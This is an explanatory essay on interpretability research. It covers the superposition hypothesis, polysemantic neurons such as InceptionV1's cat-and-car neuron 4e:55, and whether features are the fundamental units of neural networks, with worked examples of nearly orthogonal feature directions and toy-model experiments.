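# The superposition hypothesis and the claim that features are the units of neural networks

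## Features, neurons and the neuron that responds to both cats and cars

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that a trained artificial neural network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons, because the representations overlap. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, adopted it to explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. This finding counted against a 2020 theory that the basic parts of a network are features, such as "curve" or "car wheel", that a person can identify and study one at a time.

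### Layers, neurons and directions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each color), and every later layer receives the previous layer's output. Each layer consists of neurons, which are small calculations that each produce one number, called an activation, for each input. When a neuron's activation is well above zero, researchers say the neuron fires, or responds.

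The calculation itself is short. A neuron multiplies each activation a in the preceding layer by a weight w, adds up the products and a constant c, and puts out zero if the sum is negative:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + c)

Activity in the earlier neuron raises activity in the later one if the weight between them is positive, and lowers it if the weight is negative. Suppose a crude car detector has a weight of 1 from a wheel neuron, 1 from a car-window neuron and −2 from a fur neuron, with a constant of −1. If a picture activates the wheel and window neurons at 1 each, the sum is 1 and the detector fires. If a picture activates the wheel and fur neurons at 1 each, the sum is −2 and the detector stays at zero. In a real network, the weights, often millions of them, are not chosen by hand but adjusted by training until the final output is right often enough, so researchers have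 to find out afterwards what any given neuron does. Image classifiers usually repeat each neuron at every position in the image, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, such as five by five.

A layer with 500 neurons turns each input into 500 numbers, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. Each neuron is one axis of this space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in the space is a weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.8 times neuron 3 plus 0.6 times neuron 17. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one axis. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, gives an example in which adding a "black and white" neuron to a mosaic neuron produces a direction that corresponds to black-and-white mosaics.

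Researchers already disagreed somewhat about whether single neurons deserve more attention than other directions in activation space. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions about as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found that neurons were meaningful more often. In the experience reported in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seemed interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons.

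### The circuits program

The circuits program took its name and its aims from an essay by six researchers at OpenAI, *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. Most interpretability work at the time looked for a simple account of a whole network's behavior. The essay proposed to start at the other end, with individual neurons and even individual weights, and to spend thousands of hours on them if necessary. Its model was the microscope, which gave biology the cell as a new object of study. The program came with three claims:

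- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, correspond to directions in activation space, and are open to rigorous study and understanding.
- Weights connect features into circuits, small subgraphs of the network that are just as open to study.
- Analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, though its exact definition later became part of the dispute. Olah and colleagues called all three of their claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. They had only anecdotal evidence for their third claim, and thought the program could survive without it but not without the first two.

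Their best example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. These neurons, in a layer called mixed3b, respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. As a curve rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing while its neighbor in the family starts.

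The weights are consistent with this behavior. A curve detector takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and its positive weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. At each point along the arc, a matching piece of curve excites the neuron and a piece with the opposite orientation inhibits it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built a small network by hand on the same plan, and its neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. Rebuilding the detectors from a description shows an understanding of most of what they do, although none of this evidence rules out a rare second stimulus that also makes them fire, as Olah and colleagues admitted.

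### Neuron 4e:55

By contrast, neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of the same network (4e:55) responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs, according to Olah and colleagues. They call such a neuron polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated properties of the input, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to one. *Feature Visualization* had already described 4e:55 in 2017 as responding to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies, and concluded that neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

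A neuron can respond to varied inputs without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to dog heads whether they face left or right. The network detects the two orientations separately and then combines them, and "dog head" describes both.

Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to reject the idea that 4e:55 responds to something cat faces and car fronts have in common, such as their rough symmetry or their two shiny round things side by side. This technique synthesizes an image that strongly activates a neuron. It starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to raise it, and repeats. A photograph of a cat contains many details that don't affect the neuron, whereas the content of a synthesized image is there because it raised the activation. An extra term in the calculation favors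 sets of images that differ from one another, so that separate triggers can show up separately. If 4e:55 responded to a shape common to cats and cars, one would expect that shape to appear without the rest of the cat or the car. Instead, the images showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

This is good evidence, though it depends on people judging the images by eye, and the term that pushes the images apart can introduce irrelevant details. But photographs of cats and of cars also activate the neuron, so the cars are not just an artifact of the technique.

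Polysemantic neurons are a problem for the circuits program because its method is to read meaning from the weights. A positive weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron means that wheels are evidence for cars. But if each neuron has five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 pairings of an earlier meaning with a later one. Training may have made the weight positive because of one pairing, such as cat legs with cats. If the earlier neuron also responds to car fronts, the same weight makes car fronts count as evidence for cats, and other weights have to cancel the error. Researchers cannot tell from the weight alone which of the 25 pairings it serves, and they cannot change one without changing the other 24. Adding a third such neuron to the chain raises the number of combinations to 125.

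Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge. They hoped to "unfold" networks so that each such neuron became several pure features, or to train networks without these neurons. They suggested that the cause was what they named superposition, in which a network spreads a feature across many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

### How common such neurons are

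The program could set 4e:55 aside if neurons like it were rare. Early reports showed that there were others, but did not establish how many. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied a close variant of the image classifier AlexNet. For each hidden neuron they examined, they took the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most, sorted them into clusters and synthesized an image for each cluster. Some neurons in two late layers seemed to combine very different things, such as a turtle and a scuba diver. The images that most activated that neuron also included whales and sharks, so it may have had a single meaning, "something underwater". Two further visualization methods did not settle the question.

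Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took the question to language models and put a number on it. In a transformer, the standard design for such models, a feed-forward layer receives a vector x that encodes the text so far and computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here K and V are tables of weights with one row per neuron, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron's activation therefore measures how well x matches its row of K, and when the neuron fires, it contributes its row of V to the output. The model had 16 such layers with 4,096 neurons each. Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer and showed graduate students the 25 passages of training text that activated each neuron most. The students looked for every pattern that recurred in at least three of a neuron's passages, and found at least one pattern for every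 neuron and 3.6 on average.

The true number of unrelated meanings per neuron could be lower or higher than that figure, though people often treat the two as the same. It could be lower because one passage could show several patterns at once, and the students did not have to say whether the patterns were unrelated. It could be higher because 25 passages are few, and they would not include a trigger that activates the neuron more weakly.

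The largest count comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). The researchers had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of a text, and the researchers scored the description by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The description captured more than half of the variation in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent. Just over 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or higher. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and it fell in the later layers.

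Even the good scores may overstate how interpretable the neurons are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports a stricter test, in which a neuron had to activate on all the texts that fit its description and on no others. The descriptions with the highest confidence still had high error rates. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examines a neuron that OpenAI had labeled "possibly monosemantic". The method sorts about a thousand strongly activating excerpts into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. For this neuron, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

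A low score does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, however. As OpenAI pointed out, a neuron with no adequate short description could be highly polysemantic, or it could represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. The 98 percent of neurons that scored below the halfway mark include both kinds, in unknown proportions, as well as neurons that GPT-4 described badly.

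These figures are for small or old models, and later work has not replaced them with a proper census. The closest is a sample of 50 neurons in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), drawn at random from a middle layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. One annotator read the ten texts that activated each neuron most. Eight neurons followed a concept, such as a topic or a sentiment, and six followed something superficial, such as a particular word or a punctuation mark. The other 36 showed no clear pattern, which again is a wider category than "several unrelated meanings".

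Researchers continue to find neurons that respond to more than one kind of input. *NeuronScope* (2026) documents a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B whose activating inputs fall into several well-separated clusters, and *DUNE* (2026) splits one unit of the vision model DINOv2 into three meanings and another into five.

Any percentage depends partly on what counts as one meaning. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) notes that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. Words with several senses also complicate the count. If a neuron responds to "bank" beside a river and to "bank" in a sentence about loans, a standard score may credit it with two concepts when it responds to one spelling. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that, in texts containing such words, about 57 percent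 of the input pairs that activate the same supposedly polysemantic neuron share a word form and do not involve a genuinely different concept. Some of the polysemanticity in the literature is therefore an artifact of measurement. This does not explain 4e:55, because cat legs and car fronts neither share a name nor look alike.

The share of polysemantic neurons remains unknown, but there are too many plausible cases in both image and language models to treat them as a curiosity. Researchers in the circuits program responded by giving up the expectation that each feature would have its own neuron, while keeping the claim that networks consist of understandable features. If a layer holds more features than neurons, we should expect to find neurons like 4e:55, and the features are still there, along directions that are harder to locate. Changes of this kind have sometimes improved a scientific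 theory and sometimes only postponed its refutation. Did superposition improve the theory that features are the units of neural networks, or did it protect that theory from evidence that should have counted against it?

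## What the features claim asserted and what could refute it

The answer depends on what the theory claimed before anyone added superposition to it. Discussions of the features claim often run four claims together:

- The one-neuron-one-feature claim: each neuron represents exactly one feature.
- The direction claim: features correspond to directions in activation space.
- The unit claim: features are the fundamental units of a network, the parts that make up everything else in it.
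- The understandability claim: people can study features rigorously and understand them.

### What the 2020 essay asserted

Olah and colleagues asserted the direction, unit and understandability claims, but not the one-neuron-one-feature claim. Their original statement said that they often found it most helpful to talk about individual neurons, but that other combinations of neurons were sometimes more useful, especially when neurons were polysemantic.

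"Zoom In" also hedged its claim that features can be understood. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, its researchers believed that "the typical case" was an understandable neuron or, sometimes, another understandable direction. A single exception cannot refute a claim about the typical case. Counting how many neurons and directions are understandable could refute it, but nobody has a reliable count.

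The features claim was intended as both an empirical description of what networks are like and a normative recommendation about how to study them. An experiment on a network can refute the description, but the recommendation fails only if researchers who follow it learn less than they would have with another approach, and that may take years to find out.

The essay's glossary defines a feature as any scalar function of the input, meaning a rule that gives one number for each input, and treats a network's features as directions. This definition makes the claim that features are directions little more than a convention. The substantive claim is that these features typically respond to a property people can put into words. The glossary also defines "polysemantic features", using the cat-and-car neuron 4e:55 as its example, so in 2020 a single feature could have several unrelated meanings.

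### What a polysemantic neuron contradicts

One neuron like 4e:55 refutes the claim that each neuron represents one feature, but not the claim that features are directions, because the network may still represent cat faces along a direction that spans many neurons, including 4e:55. Olah and colleagues described a car feature that seemed to survive such mixing. In layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the researchers could study the feature by itself in mixed4c, they had some reason to think it still existed in the next layer.

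The unit claim also survives, although the units can no longer always be neurons. The understandability claim is harder to defend. Researchers can still list what makes 4e:55 fire, but they have trouble reasoning about its weights. If most neurons were like it, the typical neuron would not be understandable in the way the program needed.

So polysemantic neurons did not threaten to refute the core of the features claim, which consists of the direction and unit claims, but they did weaken the case for it. The evidence in 2020 came mostly from neurons that had turned out to be understandable, such as the curve detectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Where such neurons are rare, the features claim depends on features that researchers have yet to isolate.

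### Random directions

Moving from neurons to directions also makes the claim harder to test, because there are far more candidates. A layer with 500 neurons has infinitely many directions, and each gives a number for every input. If most directions look meaningful on inspection, then looking meaningful is poor evidence that the network uses a direction.

This problem is older than the circuits program. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, ranked images by the quantity

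⟨φ(x), v⟩

where φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations for image x, and v is a direction. The quantity is large when φ(x) extends far along v. If v is an axis, the top of the ranking shows what activates one neuron most. The researchers then replaced the axis with a random direction. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The image classifier AlexNet gave similar results. They concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual neurons. However, they judged the images by eye, and they showed examples without a count.

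*Network Dissection* (2017) scored how well each neuron matched each concept on a fixed list. In one layer of AlexNet, randomly rotating the axes cut the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis by 80 percent. The rotation destroys no information, since a later layer could reverse it and compute the same output. The neurons' own axes were therefore special in that layer. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks tested.

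The explanation seems to be the activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes a rotation test on ResNet-50, another image classifier. Rotation reduced interpretability in the normal network. In a modified version without an activation function at the point of measurement, rotation did not change the number of interpretable axes, though that number was much lower to begin with.

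Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in its design, such as an activation function, makes its axes special. Without a privileged basis, multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix M and the following weights by M⁻¹ would change the axes without changing what the network computes.

Language models have layers of this second sort, and the most striking result on random directions comes from the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) used four collections of sentences: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each neuron or random direction, two annotators read the ten sentences in one collection that gave it the highest values and looked for a shared pattern. They also read sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets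 were random.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern | Average number of sentences that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 6.8 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 6.9 |
| Ten random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) | 5.1 |

This layer's output has no privileged basis, so it is not surprising that its neurons did no better than random directions. The patterns also changed with the text, which is more worrying. Neuron 221's top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. In one Wikipedia set they described events and began with a date, and in the novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

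Bolukbasi and colleagues explained this partly by the layout of activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences farthest along almost any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction. A stricter test is whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent all the way along an axis. In the novels, 27 percent of neuron-word pairs passed this test. Only 7.4 percent passed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia set with the dated events.

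Newer methods have not removed the difficulty. Many researchers now look for features with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a long learned list. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

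### What the direction claim still excludes

The direction claim has to mean more than that some directions look meaningful, or it would exclude almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues give it a more exact form. A representation is linear if the layer's activation vector is a sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

where Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is the strength with which the feature is present. It follows that features add up, that a stronger feature moves the activations farther along the same line, and that a neuron in the next layer can respond to one feature by taking a weighted sum.

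Some possible representations do not fit this form. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and a property is present when exactly one of them is on and absent otherwise. No cutoff on a weighted sum of the two activations separates the cases with the property from the cases without it. If networks stored and used important properties in this way, the direction claim would be wrong about those properties.

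*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) raises a different difficulty. If directions are the right units, doubling the activations along one of them should produce more of the same effect in later layers. But later neurons switch on and off at thresholds, so scaling can also change which neurons respond, which could change what the direction means. Such a change would probably count against the direction claim if it happened within the range of activations that ordinary inputs produce, but it would be much weaker evidence far outside that range, because the network was not trained on such activations.

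Both tests require deciding first what the features are. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. In the two-neuron example, a defender could answer that the layer has two features, one for each neuron, and that the third property is not a feature of this layer. A defender can always give this answer unless "feature" has an independent definition.

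### Three definitions of a feature

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions:

- A feature is any function of the input. This makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", whereas they regarded it as a mixture of two features.
- A feature is a property of the input that people can understand. This leaves out whatever people do not understand yet, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that the protein-folding program AlphaFold might have discovered.
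- A feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron.

"Toy Models of Superposition" defines features as properties of the input that a sufficiently large neural network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. The paper calls this definition "slightly circular" and treats it as provisional. It cautions against settling on a definition too early, and cites a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos on the value of rethinking definitions.

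The preferred definition changes how the neuron 4e:55 is classified. The 2020 glossary treated it as one feature with several meanings. Under the 2022 definition, it is an anomalous neuron rather than an anomalous feature, because it carries several features that are each expected to have their own neuron in a larger network.

The definition works well for curve detectors, because researchers find them in one vision network after another, but it works less well elsewhere. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) objects that we do not know when a network is "sufficiently large". Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They counted something as a feature if it gets its own neuron at some network size, which can differ from feature to feature. "Cat face" could therefore be a feature even if a given network has no neuron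 for it, since a larger network might have one. They also expected that even arbitrarily large networks could keep many features in superposition. They conceded that the definition is unhelpful for features that researchers only hypothesize or observe in superposition, which they said is the much more common case.

The phrase "property of the input" may also be too narrow. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some features may concern an intermediate step in the computation or an upcoming output, such as "open mouth" in a system that controls a body. The survey finds no agreed definition of a feature and prefers a loose one, a unit of data useful for future computations.

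Some later work makes the unit claim true by definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, defines features as "the fundamental units of neural network representations" that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. No evidence could show that features in this sense are not fundamental. The definition leaves open whether networks contain any such units and whether there is only one correct way to divide a network into them. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* describes a layer that represents redness and cubeness to choose a word, and also represents several less important properties. It is defensible to say that this layer has two features, but other answers are defensible too.

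### The charge of circularity

The preferred definition of 2022 invites a stronger objection than "slightly circular":

1. A feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron.
2. In a sufficiently large network, therefore, each feature has its own neuron by definition.
3. According to the superposition hypothesis, a real network is a noisy simulation of such a larger network and has the same features.
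4. A polysemantic neuron in a real network therefore shows only that the network is too small.
5. Nobody has specified how large is large enough.
6. So no polysemantic neuron, in a network of any size, can count against the claim that features are the units of networks.

If this is right, the one-neuron-one-feature claim has returned, but it is now true by definition and describes a network that nobody has built. Like the third premise, Elhage and colleagues say that real networks may be simulating an imagined, much larger model with the same features and no interference.

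The second premise is too strong, however. Even if each feature gets a neuron at some network size, there may be no single size at which all of them do. If there were, the network could still contain other neurons that respond to a mixture of things or to nothing recognizable. The definition therefore does not make the one-neuron-one-feature claim true even of the imagined network.

A better reply is that a definition doesn't guarantee that anything satisfies it. A substance is soluble if it would dissolve in water, and people test this by putting it in water. Similarly, researchers could train increasingly large networks on the same images and check whether cat faces and car fronts get separate neurons. If almost no property reliably got its own neuron, or if neurons still responded to mixtures of properties at every size, networks would have few features in this sense, and the claim that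 features are their units would be false.

I think this reply is right that the definition does not, as a matter of logic, make the theory true. But it does not refute the fifth premise. If the cat-face neuron does not appear, a defender can ask for a still larger network, and the definition sets no limit on the size. The prediction can be refuted only if someone names the property and the network size in advance.

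As Elhage and colleagues note, nobody has an independent record of what the features are in real networks. Experimenters can avoid this problem in small artificial networks by choosing the features themselves. Shi and colleagues define superposition through overlapping feature directions and whether a decoder can read the features back, without mentioning a larger network. But their definition starts from a given set of features, so researchers cannot use it to determine which properties of a real network belong in that set.

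### Weak and strong linear representation

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith distinguished a weak and a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that features are directions. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are.

The claim that features are the units of neural networks needs the strong form, in which directions carry all of a network's computation. If directions carry only part of it, features are real parts of the network but not the units from which the rest is built. The headline of the 2020 essay, which uses the phrase "fundamental unit", reads like the strong form, while the remark about the typical case is more cautious. Elhage and colleagues were also cautious, hypothesizing only that linear representation is widespread.

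Evidence for the weak form does little to support the strong one. Researchers who search for directions will find the properties that networks represent as directions and may miss everything else. In 2024, Smith considered the weak form well supported, but later explained that this meant only that one can often find fairly uncontroversial examples.

Smith also identified a separate assumption, that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. This could fail even if the strong form were true. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might store a similar counter along a direction. The counter would have an exact role in the computation but match no property of the input, so someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would probably not work out its purpose. One reader commented on Smith's essay that existing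 techniques cannot distinguish a network in which the strong form is false from one in which it is true but the features make no sense to people.

What counts as a single meaning is no clearer for directions than for neurons. In Smith's example, a network represents three colors and three shapes separately, for a total of six features. A method with a long enough list of directions could instead assign one direction to each combination, such as "red circle", giving nine features.

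The main argument against the strong form is that a system can act on knowledge that it does not store as a separate item. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a long search through possible continuations, and there may be no single place where it represents the reasons for that preference. This search is a conventional procedure that runs alongside AlphaZero's neural network, so the example shows only that a machine can have tacit knowledge. Smith did not expect to find a literal search like this inside a language model. But if networks do hold much of their knowledge tacitly, circuits may be more fundamental than features, and features may be a by-product of what the circuits do.

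Smith proposed that the strong form could be refuted by a structure that clearly has a function in a network but does not fit the model of one direction per feature, and cited evidence of features that need more than one dimension. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith thought it a virtue that evidence could refute the strong form, but warned that people could protect it from counterexamples by defining "feature" more vaguely, and called this a common move.

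## How superposition works and why it makes neurons polysemantic

Superposition takes the linear form of representation described above and adds one condition. In a layer with m neurons, the activation vector h is the sum

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

As before, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength, which is zero if the feature is absent. Superposition requires the layer to represent more features (n) than it has dimensions (m).

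### Nearly orthogonal directions

If two features lie along orthogonal directions, meaning directions at right angles, a network can read either feature without picking up any of the other. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions that are all orthogonal to one another, like the three edges that meet in the corner of a room. Any further direction must overlap with at least one of them. For directions of length 1, the overlap is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for opposite ones.

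Spaces with many dimensions have far more room for directions that are almost orthogonal. If a small overlap is acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a consequence of a theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Some overlap is unavoidable, however. Shi and colleagues cite the Welch bound, by which at least one pair among n directions must have an overlap, positive or negative, of size

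√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

or more. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions this comes to 0.095, or an angle about five degrees away from a right angle.

The price of overlap is interference. To read feature i, the next layer can take the dot product of h with Wᵢ. If all directions have length 1, the result is

Wᵢ · h = xᵢ + the sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j

The first term is the correct value. The rest is interference from other active features, which makes the reading too high if it is positive and too low if it is negative.

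Absent features have xⱼ = 0 and do not interfere, so the error in a reading depends on how many features are active at once, rather than on how many the layer can represent. Suppose no overlap is larger than 0.05 and no feature is stronger than 1. If four other features are active, the reading is off by at most 0.2, whether the layer represents a thousand features or a million. If 400 are active, it could be off by 20. The interference is therefore tolerable only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues argue that many natural features are sparse. For example, most positions in an image do not contain a dog head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

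Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how many neurons superposition requires. They separate two claims that earlier work had often treated as one. The first is that the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, and the second is that each feature can be read back with a weighted sum of the activations. If at most k features are active at once and any readout method is allowed, the number of neurons needs to grow only about in proportion to k. If the readout has to be a weighted sum, the number of neurons must grow nearly as fast as k², so ten times as many active features would require roughly a hundred times as many neurons. In both cases the total number of features can still be exponential in the number of neurons. The proof that this many neurons are enough uses randomly chosen directions, so it shows that a layer can hold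 features in superposition, but not that training would produce this arrangement.

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest example, two features share a single number. Let W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, so h = x₁ − x₂, and let each feature be absent (0) or present (1). The next layer reads feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is the max(0, z) step in a neuron's calculation.

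| Features present | h | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) |

The method fails only when both features are present, because h is then the same as when both are absent. If each feature is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, this happens in 0.25 percent of inputs. The obvious alternative is to store feature 1 perfectly and always report feature 2 as absent, which is wrong 5 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods by their expected squared error, which is 2p² for the shared number and p for the alternative, where p is the probability that a feature is present. At p = 0.05, sharing produces a tenth of the error. At p = 0.5, the errors are equal.

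The ReLU is essential because, without it, the reading of feature 2 would be −1 whenever feature 1 was present alone. Shi and colleagues calculate that even the best linear readout, which multiplies h by one constant and adds another, explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the share explained is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95 percent at p = 0.05, and it approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer.

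### Five features in two dimensions

Five directions fit in a plane if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Neighboring directions have an overlap of 0.31, and non-neighboring directions have an overlap of −0.81. In the table, feature 1 lies along the axis of neuron A. The last two columns give the readings of all five features when only feature 1 is present.

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading with ReLU | Reading with bias −0.31 and ReLU |
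|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | 0 |

Neuron A has a positive activation for features 1, 2 and 5. If these were cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, the neuron would look much like neuron 4e:55, even though each feature has its own direction. Rotating the pentagon would not give each neuron a single feature, because an axis can be at right angles to at most one of the five directions. Each neuron would still respond, positively or negatively, to at least four features. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because there are more features than axes, so the features cannot all line up with the axes.

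The ReLU removes the negative interference, but features 2 and 5 still give false readings of 0.31. Adding a bias, a constant applied before the ReLU, of −0.31 removes these too, so only feature 1 has a reading above zero. The bias also lowers the correct reading to 0.69, and in the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, slightly longer feature directions compensated for this. A feature that is present but weaker than about 0.31 is still lost.

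The pentagon gives wrong readouts for some combinations of features. If features 1 and 2 are both fully present, the readout with the bias correctly gives 1 for each and 0 for the rest. But if features 1 and 3 are both fully present, their sum points exactly toward feature 2. The readout then gives 0.31 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two that are present. When each feature is independently present in 5 percent of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 2.3 percent of inputs.

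Larger arrangements work on the same principle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when such a readout identifies exactly the features that are present. One of its examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with an overlap of 1/7 or −1/7 between every pair. Whichever three features are present, absent features have readings of at most 3/7 and present ones have readings of at least 5/7, so a single bias separates them. The method is guaranteed to work only for up to three features, but it also works for many larger combinations, including one of six that the paper illustrates. For arrangements like this, the number of active features that can always be identified correctly grows with the square root of the number of neurons, whereas the number that can be identified for almost all random combinations grows nearly in proportion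 to the number of neurons.

### The 2022 experiments

Hand-picked weights can make superposition work, but that does not mean training will find them. Elhage and colleagues tested this in "Toy Models of Superposition" and noted that if networks could not represent more features than they have neurons, the hypothesis "may be comfortably dismissed". Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Generate a list x of n artificial features. Each feature is zero with probability S, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
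2. Compress the list into m numbers by computing h = Wx, which is the sum of feature directions given above.
3. Rebuild the list as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes its dot product with every feature direction, and b contains one bias per feature.
4. Adjust W and b to reduce the loss L, the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² over all features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i counts.

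This setup builds in several assumptions. The experimenters choose the features rather than discovering them, and W gives each feature a single direction. In the basic runs, the features are also sparse, independent of one another, unequal in importance and more numerous than the neurons. Elhage and colleagues argued that sparsity, unequal importance and the large number of features are plausible for real data, but they did not measure them in a real network. The experiment can therefore test whether training makes feature directions overlap when there are more features than neurons, but not whether there are features to represent, which is the more disputed part of the theory.

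The main runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As a baseline, the researchers trained a linear version without the ReLU. At every level of sparsity, it represented the five most important features in orthogonal directions and did not represent the other fifteen. The version with the ReLU did the same when all the features were always present.

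As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to represent more than five of them. The less important features went into superposition first, in pairs with opposite directions like the 1 and −1 above, while the most important ones still had their own dimensions. At high sparsity all the features were in superposition, and the network had learned negative biases to deal with positive interference, as in the pentagon. A larger run with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave essentially the same result.

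The loss explains why the ReLU matters so much. For the linear version, it behaves like the sum of two terms:

- the sum of Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² over all features, which falls as the network represents a feature more fully;
- the sum of Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all pairs, which rises with any overlap, positive or negative.

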